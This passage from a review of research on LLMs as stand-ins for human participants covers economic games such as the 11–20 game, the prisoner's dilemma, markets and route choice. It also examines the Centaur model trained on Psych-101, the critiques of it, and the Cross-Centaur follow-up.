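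Tests of 2026 models show no sign that one pattern is becoming dominant. *Cognitive Bias Signatures in Search-Equipped LLM Agents* (2026) measures confirmation bias, the tendency to favour evidence for what one already believes, in agents that can search for information. The effect was 42 and 43.5 percentage points in two versions of GPT-5.6, and between 21 and 34 in the Chinese models GLM-5, MiniMax M2.5 and Qwen3-Next. The study detected no effect in Claude Sonnet 5 or Claude Opus 5, but found one of 15 points in the older and smaller Claude Haiku 4.5.

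## Economic games and markets

In most of the tasks above, the result depended on the player's own choices and on chance. In what economists call a game, it also depends on other players' choices, so playing well requires predicting them. Economists usually compare play with the Nash equilibrium, a set of strategies in which no player could gain by changing only their own. People often depart from it, including in simple games.

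In the dictator game, one player decides how to split a sum of money with another, who has to accept the split. A selfish player would keep everything, but people on average give away between a fifth and a third. In the ultimatum game, the second player can refuse the offer, in which case neither gets anything. A second player who cared only about money would accept any positive offer, but people often reject low ones, and most first players offer close to half. In the trust game, the first player sends some money, the experimenter triples it, and the second player decides how much to return. People typically send about half of what they have and get back roughly what they sent.

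In a public goods game, each member of a group can pay into a pot, which the experimenter enlarges and shares out equally. Each member earns the most by paying nothing, though the group earns the most if everyone contributes everything. People usually start by contributing about half and contribute less as the rounds go by. In the prisoner's dilemma, two players each cooperate or defect. Defecting pays more whatever the other does, but two cooperators do better than two defectors. Many people cooperate anyway, especially when they will meet the same partner again.

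### The early case for simulation

The idea that LLMs could play these games in place of people took hold in 2022 and 2023. In *Large Language Models as Simulated Economic Agents*, Horton, Filippas and Manning (2023) called the LLM a *Homo silicus*, after *Homo economicus*, the rational person of economic theory. Economists give *Homo economicus* a budget and preferences and work out what it would do. Horton and his colleagues argued that an LLM can be used the same way because its training text includes many discussions of what to buy, how to bargain and what is fair. They wanted to use simulations mainly to try out ideas cheaply, and they accepted that the results need to be confirmed in experiments with people.

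Their first draft used versions of GPT-3. A revision from February 2026 uses newer models, and its dictator games had mixed results. In one game, 52% of the original human subjects had preferred an equal split of 400 each to an unequal split with a larger total. When the prompt didn't specify a preference, GPT-4o, Claude 3.5 Sonnet and DeepSeek tended to choose the larger total in these games, while Llama 3 70B tended to choose the larger payoff for itself. Each model also gave much the same answer every time. When the prompt told a model to care only about fairness, only about the total or only about itself, it nearly always chose accordingly. These results show that the models follow instructions, but not which instructions would make them resemble people.

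In *Using Large Language Models to Simulate Multiple Humans*, Aher, Arriaga and Kalai (2022) reran classic experiments with simulated participants who differed only in title and surname. In their ultimatum game, Mr. Wagner might offer Ms. Huang $4 out of $10, which she could accept or reject. With the most capable of the five OpenAI models they tried, responders almost always accepted half or more and rarely accepted $1 or nothing, much as people do. With the smallest model, the size of the offer did not affect whether responders accepted it. With the most capable model, simulated men accepted $2 from women 60% of the time, while simulated women accepted $2 from men 20% of the time. Human studies also report gender differences, but not consistent ones.

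Aher and colleagues wrote new versions of three of their four experiments to guard against data leakage. The exception was the ultimatum game, their only economic game, so recall is hardest to rule out there. They found a different problem when they asked simulated people general-knowledge questions. With the newer models, most of the simulated people gave the melting point of aluminium as exactly 660°C. They called this a hyper-accuracy distortion and suspected that post-training for truthfulness had caused it.

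*Can Large Language Model Agents Simulate Human Trust Behavior?* (2024) reports that LLM agents behaved like people in the trust game, and that the match was particularly close for GPT-4. But *Propensity to trust in Large Language Models* points out that such studies usually rely on one very simple decision, a choice of numbers within fixed payoffs. *Can AI with High Reasoning Ability Replicate Human-like Decision Making* (2024) describes a 2023 test in which agents differed from people, making fair choices more often in both the dictator game and the prisoner's dilemma.

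### A game that the models had not memorised

All of these games are famous, so *Take Caution in Using LLMs as Human Surrogates* (Gao, Burtch and colleagues, 2024) uses a less famous one from *The 11–20 Money Request Game* (Arad and Rubinstein, 2012). Two players each ask for a whole number of shekels from 11 to 20, and each receives what they ask for. A player who asks for exactly one shekel less than the other gets an extra 20 shekels.

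The obvious and safest request is 20, which economists call level 0. A player who expects the other to ask for 20 should ask for 19 to collect 39 (level 1). A player who expects 19 should ask for 18 to collect 38 (level 2), and one who expects 18 should ask for 17 to collect 37 (level 3). The steps continue down to 11. Nobody can undercut 11, so the best reply to it is 20, and the cycle starts again.

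Because of this circle, no pair of fixed requests is an equilibrium, and players have to choose among requests at random. In equilibrium, every request that players use must earn the same on average. Asking for 20 earns 20. Asking for 19 earns 19 plus 20 times the chance that the other player asks for 20, so that chance must be 5%. The same reasoning gives 10% for 19, 15% for 18, 20% for 17 and 25% for 16, which leaves 25% for 15.

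Arad and Rubinstein gave the game to 108 economics students in Tel Aviv who had not studied game theory. The last column below, calculated from their results, shows what each request would earn on average against those students.

| Request | Equilibrium | Students | Average earnings against the students |
|---|---|---|---|
| 20 | 5% | 6% | 20.0 |
| 19 | 10% | 12% | 20.2 |
| 18 | 15% | 30% | 20.4 |
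| 17 | 20% | 32% | 23.0 |
| 16 | 25% | 6% | 22.4 |
| 15 | 25% | 1% | 16.2 |
| 11 to 14 | 0% | 13% | 14.2 or less |

Nearly three quarters of the students asked for 17, 18 or 19, and most of them explained their choice using the steps above. Almost none went beyond three steps.

Gao and colleagues ran the game 1,000 times on each of eight models in early 2024, including GPT-4, GPT-3.5, Claude 3 Opus and Llama 3 70B. The advanced models mostly asked for 19 or 20, but GPT-3.5's requests were scattered over the whole range, more widely than people's. All eight models' distributions of requests differed significantly from the students'. Larger models were not reliably closer to people than smaller ones.

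This failure differs from hyper-rationality. Against the students, a request of 19 would have earned about 3 shekels less per game than a request of 17, so the advanced models' usual choices were neither typical of people nor profitable. Some of the explanations from the two Claude 3 models also got the rule backwards and gave the bonus for asking one shekel more. Choices based on that misreading can't be classed as one step of reasoning, or as any other level, in this game.

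In one variant of the game, a request of 20 also wins the bonus if the other player asks for 11. People then choose 19 more often and reason less deeply, but GPT-4 and Claude 3 Opus did not change their choices, and GPT-3.5 moved towards 12. The models sometimes responded to changes that should have made no difference. GPT-4, for example, asked for higher amounts when the prompt was in Chinese than when it was in English.

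Gao and colleagues also asked the models to write out the instructions of the 11–20 game and of the beauty contest, a famous game in which players try to guess a fraction of the average guess. The models described the beauty contest correctly 75 to 100% of the time and the 11–20 game almost never. Other researchers had found that LLMs reason at least as deeply as people in the beauty contest, so memory may account for some of that success. The test can't settle this, because a model may have absorbed a game's results without being able to recite its rules, and because the two games differ in more than how well known they are. All of these models predate the reasoning models that came so close to the calculated best choice on gambles, so the results are weak evidence of how a current model would play.

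### Playing the same partner again

People usually deal with each other more than once. Akata, Schulz and colleagues (2025), in *Playing repeated games with large language models*, had GPT-4 and four other models from 2022 and 2023 play ten-round games against one another and against simple programs. In their prisoner's dilemma, mutual cooperation earned each player 8 points and mutual defection 5, while a lone defector got 10 and the other player nothing. One of the programs defected only in the first round. GPT-4 cooperated in that round, then defected in the other nine.

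Nine rounds of defecting against a program that cooperates regardless earn GPT-4 90 points, while nine rounds of cooperating would earn it 72. But the two players together get 100 points instead of 154, and a human partner would be unlikely to go on cooperating. GPT-4 remained as harsh when the wording, labels and currency changed, but it did forgive when the prompt mentioned that players sometimes make mistakes. People also become more forgiving when experimenters tell them this.

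The second game studied closely is a coordination problem known as the Battle of the Sexes. Two players want to make the same choice but prefer different options. If they match, the player who prefers that option gets 10 points and the other gets 7. If they don't, both get nothing. People often solve this by taking turns. When GPT-4 played against a program that alternated between the options, it kept choosing its own favourite, so the two matched in only half the rounds. GPT-4 would score 50 points over ten rounds this way, compared with 85 if it took turns.

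Here GPT-4 lowered its own score by not taking turns, even though, when asked, it correctly predicted the program's alternating moves from the fifth round on. When Akata and colleagues had it make that prediction before each choice, it began to take turns. They tested both versions with 195 people, who played ten rounds of each game. People coordinated better with the version that predicted first and were more likely to think it was human.

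The remedy suggests that the set-up caused part of the problem, because GPT-4 had to answer with a single token and could not reason first. Models that reason before answering may not need the extra instruction. The results also conflict with the 2023 test in which agents were fairer than people, so it is hard to say that LLMs as a class are more cooperative or more selfish than people. Their behavior seems to depend on the model, the prompt and whether the game repeats.

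### Groups on a network and on the road

Among people, cooperation also depends on who plays with whom. In an earlier experiment, players arranged in a ring each played a prisoner's dilemma simultaneously with the same few neighbours. Cooperation persisted when the ratio of its benefit to its cost was larger than the number of neighbours, but not when the experimenters reshuffled the partners every round. Han, Battu and colleagues (2025), in *Static network structure cannot stabilize cooperation among large language model agents*, repeated this experiment with groups of 8 and 25 agents and told the models to act as a human would.

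About half of the GPT-3.5 agents cooperated, regardless of the number of neighbours or the size of the benefit. GPT-4 agents were tested under conditions that favour cooperation among people, with eight players, two neighbours each and a benefit six times the cost. They cooperated more with reshuffled partners than with fixed ones, whereas people cooperate more with fixed partners. Han, Battu and colleagues conclude that LLMs do not adapt to network structure as people do. This is clearly right for GPT-3.5 but a little too strong for GPT-4, whose cooperation in the larger groups was high when neighbours were few and benefits large, and fell in denser networks.

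On roads, by contrast, drivers do best when they don't all choose the same route. Wang, Jiang and colleagues (2025), in *Comparing AI and human decision-making mechanisms in daily collaborative experiments*, had groups of 15 commute for 40 simulated days, with nine starting from one place and six from another. Each starting point had its own slow local road, and both had access to a shared expressway that was faster until it filled up. Everyone chose a route four times a day. In equilibrium, all routes take about equally long, and the 15 travel times add up to 240.

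| | People | Reinforcement learning | GPT-3.5 | GPT-4 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Total travel time of the 15 commuters | 270 | 246 | 370 | 339 |
| Standard deviation of individual travel times | 5.0 | 4.9 | 23.5 | 18.8 |
| Route changes per commuter per day | 0.78 | 0.71 | 0.17 | 1.24 |

The reinforcement learning column shows results for a much simpler program that learns by trial and error from its own travel times. Its results were closer to people's than either LLM's on every row. The LLM commuters did learn, and most GPT-3.5 agents began on the expressway, jammed it, and then spread out. But near the end of the experiment, the LLM commuters' routes were still further from equilibrium than people's were. This is probably partly because copies of one model tend to make the same decision when they read similar information, and commuters who all choose the same road jam it. One model changed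 routes more often than people did and the other less often, so no single correction for "LLM behaviour" would fix both.

### Markets

In a market, expectations can bring about the very prices that people expect. del Rio-Chanona, Pangallo and Hommes (2025), in *Can Generative AI agents behave like humans?*, used a laboratory market in which six participants forecast the next price for 50 rounds and earn more the closer they come. The price depends on the average of their forecasts, F, plus a little noise. In one version

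price = 20/21 × (F + 3)

and in the other

price = 20/21 × (123 − F)

If everyone forecasts 60, both formulas give a price of 60. If everyone forecasts 70, the first formula gives 69.5, so the forecasters were nearly right and have little reason to change their minds. This is positive feedback, as in a housing boom. The second formula gives 50.5. This is negative feedback, as when farmers who expect a high price plant so much that the price falls.

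In the original experiment, people brought the price in the negative-feedback market to 60 within about ten rounds. GPT-4 agents took 10 to 15 rounds, and GPT-3.5 agents about 25. In the positive-feedback market, people often produced price swings resembling bubbles. GPT-3.5 agents also produced large swings, though slower ones, while with GPT-4 agents the price quickly settled a little above 60.

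The researchers estimated how far each participant expected the latest price change to continue, where 0 means not at all and 1 means in full. People averaged 0.67 with positive feedback and 0 with negative. GPT-4 agents came close to both figures. This is one of the better results for simulation, because the agents resembled people in how they forecast as well as in the outcome, and a single model reproduced the difference between the two conditions. The agents still varied less than people, and did not split into the two distinct types found among human forecasters in the positive-feedback market.

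Two details weaken the resemblance. First, the agents always saw the full price history, but a setting determined how many rounds of their own earlier reasoning they also saw. GPT-4's markets settled down with three or five rounds but not with one, so whether the market looked human depended on a setting the researchers chose. Second, the chart of a GPT-3.5 bubble bursting looks like a loss of confidence, but the price stopped rising when one agent lowered its forecast by 2.5 while its written reasoning still predicted a further rise. Del Rio-Chanona and colleagues attribute the drop to randomness in the model's output.

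### When the totals match and the people do not

The clearest warning against relying on totals comes from a study of newer models, *Similar aggregate but divergent disaggregate responses in human and AI* (Tao, Wang and colleagues, 2026). People, DeepSeek-V3.2 and Qwen3-Max played online shoppers, each in five groups of twelve. Standard delivery took about three days and slow delivery took seven. Each day of waiting cost a third of the shoppers 18 yuan, a third 10 yuan and a third 3 yuan. At first both kinds of delivery were free, and people and both models chose standard delivery at least 98% of the time.

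The researchers then added carbon credits. Each item sent by standard delivery cost 5 credits, and each item sent by slow delivery earned 6. After 20 days, shoppers received 2.1 yuan for each credit they held or paid 4.2 yuan for each credit they owed. Switching one item to slow delivery gains 11 credits, worth 23.1 yuan to a shopper who holds credits and 46.2 yuan to one who owes them. The four extra days cost the three types of shopper 72, 40 and 12 yuan. The most impatient shoppers should therefore always choose standard delivery, and the most patient should always choose slow delivery. Those in the middle should choose slow delivery only until they no longer owe credits, which means using standard delivery for about 6 items in 11. Averaged over the three types, the share of items sent by standard delivery should fall to about 51%.

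Use of standard delivery fell to 46% among people, 51% with DeepSeek and 45% with Qwen. The differences were not statistically significant, but with five groups of each kind, the study could have missed moderate ones. These totals alone don't establish that either model can stand in for shoppers, because a total of 51% would also result if all three types of shopper used standard delivery about half the time. The models no longer resembled people when Tao and colleagues looked at each type separately and at how choices changed from round to round. People adjusted gradually and never completely, while the models' choices changed in ways that differed from people's and from each other's. The simulation could therefore forecast total emissions fairly well and still be wrong about who pays the penalty or how long the scheme needs before it works.

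### Can human data repair the agents?

Several groups have tried to make agents more human-like by giving them information about real people. Gao and colleagues tested most of the standard methods on the 11–20 game. Adding the demographic details of 143 Americans to the prompt did not help. When given worked examples, the models copied the numbers in them. Access to the original article brought GPT-4 and GPT-3.5 closer to people, but the difference remained significant. Only fine-tuning (further training on examples) produced a distribution of choices that did not differ significantly from that of the 108 students used for comparison. However, the researchers had fine-tuned GPT-4o on those same students' choices, so the result shows that the model can reproduce the choices it was trained on, but not whether it would match people in any other game.

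Kitadai, Fukasawa and Nishino (2025), in *Bias-Adjusted LLM Agents for Human-Like Decision-Making via Behavioral Economics*, used data from outside the game, a survey that had measured 21 traits, such as altruism, patience and risk aversion, in 1,000 Americans. They gave each agent one respondent's scores and had the agents play an ultimatum game over 100 coins. Without the scores, GPT-4o, Claude 3.7 Sonnet and Gemini 2.5 Pro accepted almost any offer above 20 coins. Agents given the scores rejected more of the unfair offers. With the best set of traits, the distance between the agents' and people's responses shrank by 58 to 69%. For proposals it shrank by only 14 to 33%, perhaps because a proposer has to anticipate someone else's reaction.

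The larger gain is less impressive than it looks because the traits include dislike of having less than others and willingness to punish, the usual explanations for rejecting low offers. The prompt therefore comes close to telling the responder what to do. The best set of traits also varied. Gemini's responders did better with 6 traits than with all 21, and nobody could have known that without the human results. Kitadai and colleagues acknowledge that they tested only one game and that the survey and game data come from different people, so their study can't show whether an agent with a given person's scores plays as that person would.

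A stricter test fits the agents to one set of games and scores them on another. Horton and colleagues did this with their three personas. They first found the mixture of personas that best reproduced human choices in six dictator games. For GPT-4o, it was 53% self-interested, 37% concerned with the total payoff and 10% concerned with fairness. They then tested the mixtures on two-stage games, in which the first player either takes a given split or lets the second player choose between two others. Across the four models, the mean squared error in the share choosing each option was 0.094 for the mixtures, about half the 0.182 for agents without personas.

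That is evidence of generalisation, since nothing from the two-stage games went into the mixture, but it is modest. With an error of 0.094, the simulated share was typically off by about 31 percentage points. Guessing 50% in all six of the original dictator games would have given an error of 0.074, though the same guess could give a higher error in the two-stage games. Both sets of games also come from the same 2002 article, which is probably in the training data. Horton and colleagues cite later work by two of them in which agents built this way predicted choices in new settings better than unadjusted agents did.

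Gao and colleagues see a paradox in fine-tuning: it needs a large amount of good human data, but simulation was meant to help where such data are scarce. The persona mixtures partly avoid this problem because they need only group percentages from a few related games. But researchers still have to run each new game with some people to find out whether the mixture also works for it.

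## Models trained on human choices: Centaur and its critics

The fine-tuned GPT-4o that matched people in the 11–20 game had learned from 108 students playing that one game. A team led by the cognitive scientist Marcel Binz fine-tuned a single model, Centaur, on people's choices in 160 psychology experiments. In *A foundation model to predict and capture human cognition*, Binz, Akata and colleagues (2025) claim that Centaur can "predict and simulate human behaviour" in any experiment that can be described in words. If they are right, researchers could try out a new experiment on Centaur before collecting human data.

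### How a choice becomes training text

The training data, called Psych-101, contain 10,681,650 choices by 60,092 people. Binz and colleagues picked experiments that had public choice-by-choice data and that they could put into words without losing much information. These include gambles, memory tests and bandit tasks, in which a player learns by trial and error which of several options pays best. The researchers transcribed the experiments by hand. Each transcript gives the instructions, then every choice one participant made, in order.

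Liu and Ding (2025), in *Can Centaur truly simulate human cognition?*, reproduce part of one such text. The participant is learning which trees grow well in each of two gardens, and presses I to plant a tree or J to reject it. The text for one round describes a tree for the North garden with leafiness level 4 and branchiness level 1. It then reports that the participant pressed J and got 0 points, and that planting the tree would have earned 50. Double angle brackets around the J mark it as a human choice.

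During training, the model reads everything up to the opening brackets and gives a probability to each possible next token. The loss for that round is the negative log-likelihood of J alone, which is 0.22 if the model gave J a probability of 0.8. The loss excludes the model's predictions of the trees, the points and the instructions, so training adjusts the model only to predict what people chose.

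The starting point was Llama 3.1 70B, an open model from Meta with 70 billion weights. Binz and colleagues left those weights alone and added small trainable matrices to each layer. Where a layer used to turn its input X into XW, it now produces

Y = XW + αXL₁L₂

Here W holds the original weights, α is a scaling factor, and L₁ and L₂ are the new matrices, which take little compute to train because they share a dimension of only 8. This method adds 0.15% to the number of weights, or about ten new weights for every choice in the data. One pass through Psych-101 took about five days on a single graphics processor. Longer training led to overfitting, in which the model fits its training data more closely but predicts new cases less well.

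### What Centaur predicts

Binz and colleagues trained Centaur on data from 90% of the participants in each experiment and tested it on the rest. They compared it with the original Llama and with cognitive models, which are formulas psychologists have developed for particular tasks, such as prospect theory for gambles. They then tested on experiments that were not in Psych-101. The scores are negative log-likelihoods, so lower is better.

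| | Centaur | Llama | Cognitive model |
|---|---|---|---|
| New participants in the training experiments | 0.44 | 0.58 | 0.56 |
| Planning task with a new cover story | 0.51 | 0.63 | 0.61 |
| Bandit task with a third option added | 0.42 | 0.62 | 0.98 |
| Logical reasoning | 1.65 | 1.92 | none |

In all but one experiment, Centaur predicted new participants' choices better than the cognitive models did. Its average loss of 0.44 means that it typically gave a probability of 64% (e^−0.44) to what the person did, a moderate improvement on the cognitive models' 57%.

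The planning task, called the two-step task, tests whether people plan ahead or just repeat choices that were rewarded. Psych-101 includes a version about spaceships, and the new version was about magic carpets. The comparison on the three-option bandit favours Centaur because the cognitive model had to use settings fitted to a two-option task. The cognitive model's score of 0.98 is close to the 1.10 for pure guessing. There was no cognitive model to compare with Centaur on logical reasoning, which Binz and colleagues had deliberately kept out of Psych-101.

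Even the comparison in the first row isn't quite fair to the cognitive models. Namazova, Brondetta and colleagues (2025), in *Not Yet AlphaFold for the Mind*, point out that psychologists usually fit a cognitive model to each participant separately, whereas here one set of parameters had to serve everyone. Centaur can adapt to each participant because it reads their earlier choices before predicting the next one. The comparison does show how well each model predicts people whose data weren't used to fit it, which is what Binz and colleagues set out to test, but it doesn't establish that Centaur would beat a cognitive model fitted in the usual way.

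Centaur's uncertainty also helped to predict how long people took to answer. A statistical model based on Centaur's uncertainty accounted for 87% of the variance in response times, compared with 75% for one based on Llama's. So most of the ability to predict response times didn't depend on training with human choices.

Binz and colleagues conclude that they have a domain-general model of human behaviour, and that the next step is to turn it into a unified theory of cognition. Orr, Cranford and colleagues (2025) recall in *Not Even Wrong* that an earlier draft of the paper went further and presented Centaur as the first true unified model of human cognition. In the New York Times article *Scientists Use A.I. to Mimic the Mind, Warts and All*, the Stanford cognitive scientist Russ Poldrack, one of the paper's peer reviewers, called Centaur the first model to do all these tasks "in a way that's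 just like a human subject".

### Predictions without the instructions

Someone taking part in an experiment has to know the rules. Liu and Ding tested whether Centaur needs them too, using the four tasks on which it had predicted people best. They altered the text in three ways:

- They deleted the instructions but kept the account of each round.
- They replaced the instructions with an order to output J whenever the opening brackets appeared, whatever else the text contained.
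- They deleted everything except the choices, which left a string of letters.

Centaur still beat the cognitive models on all four tasks both without instructions and with the false ones. It beat them on two tasks with only the letters. It always did best with the original text, so the wording affects its predictions. Liu and Ding conclude that Centaur does not truly understand the instructions and relies on superficial statistical cues.

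The false order is weaker evidence for this than it seems. Binz and colleagues trained Centaur to predict what participants did, not to obey commands. After a few rounds, the text shows the participant also pressing other keys, and a person asked to guess the next key would stop believing the order too. Deleting the instructions isn't a clean test either, because a round that reports the tree, the key and the points forgone reveals most of the rules.

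The string of letters is harder to explain away, because it contains no description of the task at all. It does contain a record of the person's habits. Suppose a participant with two options repeats the previous choice 80% of the time. A rule that always gives repetition a probability of 0.8 has an average loss of

−(0.8 ln 0.8 + 0.2 ln 0.2) = 0.50

compared with 0.69 for guessing. The rule achieves this without any information about the rewards. Beating a cognitive model in this way may also say as much about the cognitive model as about Centaur, since a formula that leaves out habits will lose to one that includes them.

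In *Centaur May Have Learned a Shortcut that Explains Away Psychological Tasks*, Xie and Zhu tried to separate the information in the task from the information in the history of choices. Centaur outperformed the cognitive models even when the text contained no psychological task, but it did poorly on other tasks when they removed the history of choices. They attribute much of Centaur's advantage to dependencies between one choice and the next.

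The Centaur team's own supplementary analysis is consistent with this. For both a large set of gambles and a set of choices between sooner and later payments, the team estimated a noise ceiling, the best score possible if every choice were independent of the others. Centaur exceeded it, which it could do only by using patterns across choices. When the team presented each choice on its own, Centaur only matched the cognitive models.

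A model can legitimately use a participant's past choices to predict the next one. Someone who has turned down nine gambles in a row is probably cautious, and a good forecaster should expect a tenth refusal. But the loss doesn't distinguish caution from a habit of pressing the left-hand key, and only caution would carry over to an experiment with a different layout. A researcher planning a new experiment also has no past choices to give Centaur, so the model has to generate them itself.

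### Centaur as a synthetic participant

Namazova and colleagues tested Centaur in this way, feeding its own choices back to it in place of a person's. One of their three tasks shows why good prediction doesn't guarantee good simulation. A player chooses between two options for 100 rounds. The first option gives a reward 80% of the time and the second 20%. After round 50, the odds swap without warning.

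A person might pick the first option for 55 rounds and the second for the remaining 45. A rule that always predicts a repeat of the previous choice would correctly predict 98 of the 99 choices after round one. It would miss only the switch, which the experiment was designed to study. If the rule were used to generate choices instead of predicting a person's, it would repeat its first choice in every round.

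Centaur had some of the same trouble. Over 32 simulated runs, it moved away from the first option only weakly after the swap, and in some runs not at all. The original Llama predicted less accurately but switched more convincingly when it played alone. Both models were compared with artificial data from a standard learning formula, which moves an option's value part of the way towards each new reward. The result is therefore clearer evidence that Centaur failed to learn from the swap than that it differs from real people.

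The other two comparisons used human data. In the horizon task, the experimenter dictates the first four choices between two options, and the player then gets either one free choice or six. People explore more when they have six, because they can still use what they find out. Centaur did not reproduce this effect, and its share of best choices did not rise over the rounds as people's did. Yet the task was in Psych-101, and Centaur predicted people's choices in it about as well as the specialised model did.

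Namazova and colleagues say that Centaur's ability to generate behaviour was largely untested, but Binz and colleagues had run three simulations, including one of this task. They reported an average score of 54.1 for Centaur and 52.8 for people, and a similar amount of exploration. The scores are consistent with the later result, since two players can earn the same average by making different choices, but the findings on exploration are harder to reconcile with it. Binz and colleagues inferred exploration from a fitted parameter, while Namazova and colleagues tracked the share of best choices round by round, which is closer to what a researcher would see in a simulated experiment.

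The third task, Wisconsin card sorting, was not in Psych-101. Centaur made far more errors than people, both by keeping to an old rule and by abandoning a correct one. The specialised model beat Centaur at both prediction and simulation. Unlike Centaur, most of the ordinary LLMs in the card-sorting test described earlier did better than people.

Namazova and colleagues tested Centaur on only three tasks, and it may do better on others. A simple mistake in their set-up is unlikely, because Binz gave them feedback on how to use and evaluate the model. Their results bear directly on one use that Binz and colleagues suggest, which is to run a planned study on Centaur to see which design gives the largest effect or how many participants it needs. If the simulated participants don't show the effect that the task was built to measure, both estimates will be wrong.

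### Is prediction enough?

Even if a later version fixed these faults, some critics would still deny that it explained anything about the mind. In *Centaur: A model without a theory*, Bowers and colleagues (2025) welcome Psych-101 as a resource but argue that nobody has tested Centaur severely, that it behaves implausibly when the experiment changes in simple ways, and that a perfect imitation would still leave psychologists without a theory.

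A severe test is one that a model would probably fail if the claim about it were false. Jeffrey Bowers had already called for such tests in research on image recognition. *Severe testing of deep learning models of cognition (ii)* (2026) recounts that many researchers inferred from the accuracy of neural networks that these recognise objects as people do, and that Bowers and his co-authors found the evidence for this remarkably weak. Predicting the next choice isn't a severe test of whether Centaur thinks like a person, because a model can do it fairly well from habits alone, as the string of letters shows.

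Bowers and colleagues ran harsher tests. The University of Bristol's *Professor Jeffery Bowers Calls New AI Model of Human Mind 'Absurd'* reports that Centaur's short-term memory and reaction times differed considerably from people's. This doesn't contradict the 87% figure for response times, because Binz and colleagues related people's times to the model's uncertainty and did not measure how fast the model responded.

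Orr and colleagues think Centaur lacks the mechanisms that let a theory of the mind rule out some behaviour. For example, no serious theory of memory allows people to remember long lists better than short ones, but if someone trained Centaur on invented data with that pattern, it would probably learn it as well as a real one. The finished model doesn't fit everything. In one of Binz and colleagues' simulations, it predicted human strategies in economic games with 64% accuracy and those of an artificial player with only 35%, much as people do. But that selectivity came from the human data, so it doesn't explain why people behave as they do.

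Orr and colleagues also object that Centaur does not take the same test as the people it is compared with. Many participants in Psych-101 looked at pictures or answered under time pressure, while Centaur reads a description of what happened. In a go/no-go task, for instance, people must press a key at one signal and hold back at another, but reading that a signal appeared doesn't require either. The objection would be easy to settle by giving people the text version, as Orr and colleagues suggest.

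A later paper from the same group is less persuasive. In *Zenon's Demon and the Denial of Domain-Generality for Transformer-Based Computational Models*, Orr, Cranford and colleagues (2026) argue that Centaur performs one task, not 160, because in every experiment it reads the start of a story about a participant and continues it. They count two tasks as different only if the procedures for carrying them out differ. But under that definition, no program that handles all its problems with one procedure would count as general, however varied the problems. The argument does count against treating Centaur as a participant, but that is a separate question from how widely its predictions hold.

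Binz and colleagues found that Centaur's internal activity predicted brain scans of 94 people doing the two-step task better than Llama's did. However, Da Pelo, Donvito and colleagues (2026) report in *Taming the Centaur(s) with LAPITHS* that models not trained on human choices can also align closely with brain activity. Other LLMs that had only been given information about the task fitted people's choices almost as well as Centaur did, and some of the differences were not statistically significant. Da Pelo and colleagues call it an ascription fallacy to infer from matching behaviour that a machine works as people do.

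### A case where prediction helped

The best answer to these critics is an example in the original paper. Four experts of differing reliability had rated each of two products as good (1) or bad (0), and participants compared the products. Binz and colleagues gave people's choices to a version of DeepSeek-R1 and asked for an explanation. One explanation it gave was that people pick the product with more good ratings and, in a tie, follow the most reliable expert.

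The researchers turned this into a formula and measured its fit with the Akaike information criterion, which penalises extra parameters and is lower for better models. The formula scored 181.7 and Centaur 72.5, so the choices contained some regularity that the formula missed. They then looked at the cases where Centaur did much better. In these, people had chosen the product with fewer good ratings because a more reliable expert liked it. The new formula blended the two strategies, giving the experts, from most to least reliable, the weights

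σ × (1, 0.5, 0.25, 0.125) + (1 − σ) × (1, 1, 1, 1)

where σ, between 0 and 1, is how far a person favours the reliable experts. Take a product that only the best expert likes and another that only the second and third like. The first is worth 1, and the second is worth 2 − 1.25σ, so the formula favours the first product when σ is above 0.8. The new formula scored 71.7, as good as Centaur, and a psychologist can read it.

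In this example, the researchers used Centaur to see that there was more to explain about the choices, and where to look, though the model didn't supply the explanation. This contributes to theory whether or not Centaur resembles a mind. However, the participants came from the test portion of Psych-101, so Centaur had almost certainly trained on other people's choices in the same experiment. Researchers have yet to show that the method works as well on an experiment that is new to the model.

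### The same person in another task

Psych-101 doesn't follow people from one experiment to another, which limits its use for simulating individuals. Centaur can't learn from it whether, say, people who take risks with money also share more of it. *Cross-Centaur* (Asano, Suganuma and colleagues, 2026) aims to fill this gap with a public dataset of 261,551 decisions by 591 people in the United States. The dataset covers 12 tasks in four families: bandits, trade-offs involving risk or delay, structure (such as learning categories), and social decisions such as the ultimatum game. Each person did six tasks, drawn from two of the families.

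They began with Qwen3-8B, a much smaller model than Llama 3.1 70B, and trained it first on Psych-101 and then on the new data. They call the model Centaur after the first stage and Cross-Centaur after the second. This Centaur isn't the one Binz and colleagues built, so "small Centaur" is a clearer name for it. Cross-Centaur predicts a person's choices in one task from a description of that task, a description of a different task and the person's record in the different task. Its input also includes each choice the person has already made in the task being predicted, so the record from the other task can improve predictions only by adding information those choices don't reveal.

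Asano and colleagues tested the models on people whose data they had held back. Cross-Centaur's loss was lower than small Centaur's in every comparison between different tasks, by 0.041 to 0.082. The largest drop, from 0.802 to 0.720, was for trade-off tasks predicted from a task in another family. This means the probability typically given to the person's actual choice rose from 45% to 49%. Plain Qwen3-8B had a lower loss than small Centaur in five of the eight comparisons, including this one, where it scored 0.754. Training a model of this size on Psych-101 therefore often made its predictions in new tasks worse. Binz and colleagues had also found that a small version of their model generalised less well.

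Much of Cross-Centaur's gain probably comes from practice on these 12 tasks rather than from knowledge of the person. Asano and colleagues tested this by replacing the person's record in the first task with a stranger's. The table gives Cross-Centaur's losses, which come from a separate comparison and so can be compared only with each other.

| Family of the task predicted | Own record, same family | Stranger's record, same family | Own record, other family | Stranger's record, other family |
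|---|---|---|---|---|
| Bandits | 0.776 | 0.804 | 0.754 | 0.756 |
| Trade-offs | 0.802 | 0.877 | 0.656 | 0.658 |
| Structure | 0.773 | 0.777 | 0.771 | 0.771 |
| Social | 1.094 | 1.130 | 1.120 | 1.125 |

A person's own record helps predict their choices in other tasks from the same family, most of all for trade-offs. Someone who gambles in one task tends to gamble in the next. A record from a different family lowers the loss by at most 0.005, which means the model gives about half a percent more probability to the choice the person made. For bandits, Cross-Centaur did slightly better with no record (0.745) than with the person's record from another family.

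Asano and colleagues conclude that Cross-Centaur uses evidence about a person from one task in another. The table supports this for related tasks. However, their main test includes in its average cases where the first and second tasks are the same, which makes the transfer look stronger than it is. The near-zero difference between families could arise because people have few tendencies that carry over from bandit tasks to bargaining, because 600 people are too few for a model to learn them, or because a person's first choices in the new task already reveal them.

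Cross-Centaur's advantage also shrank when Asano and colleagues excluded a task from the second stage of training. It then beat small Centaur on nine of the 12 tasks and lost on three, mostly by less than 0.01 either way. In one bandit task, they compared how many points each person lost by not choosing the best option with the loss that Cross-Centaur's predictions implied. The two correlated at 0.84, but the predicted losses varied less from person to person than the real ones.

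## Simulating real individuals and public opinion

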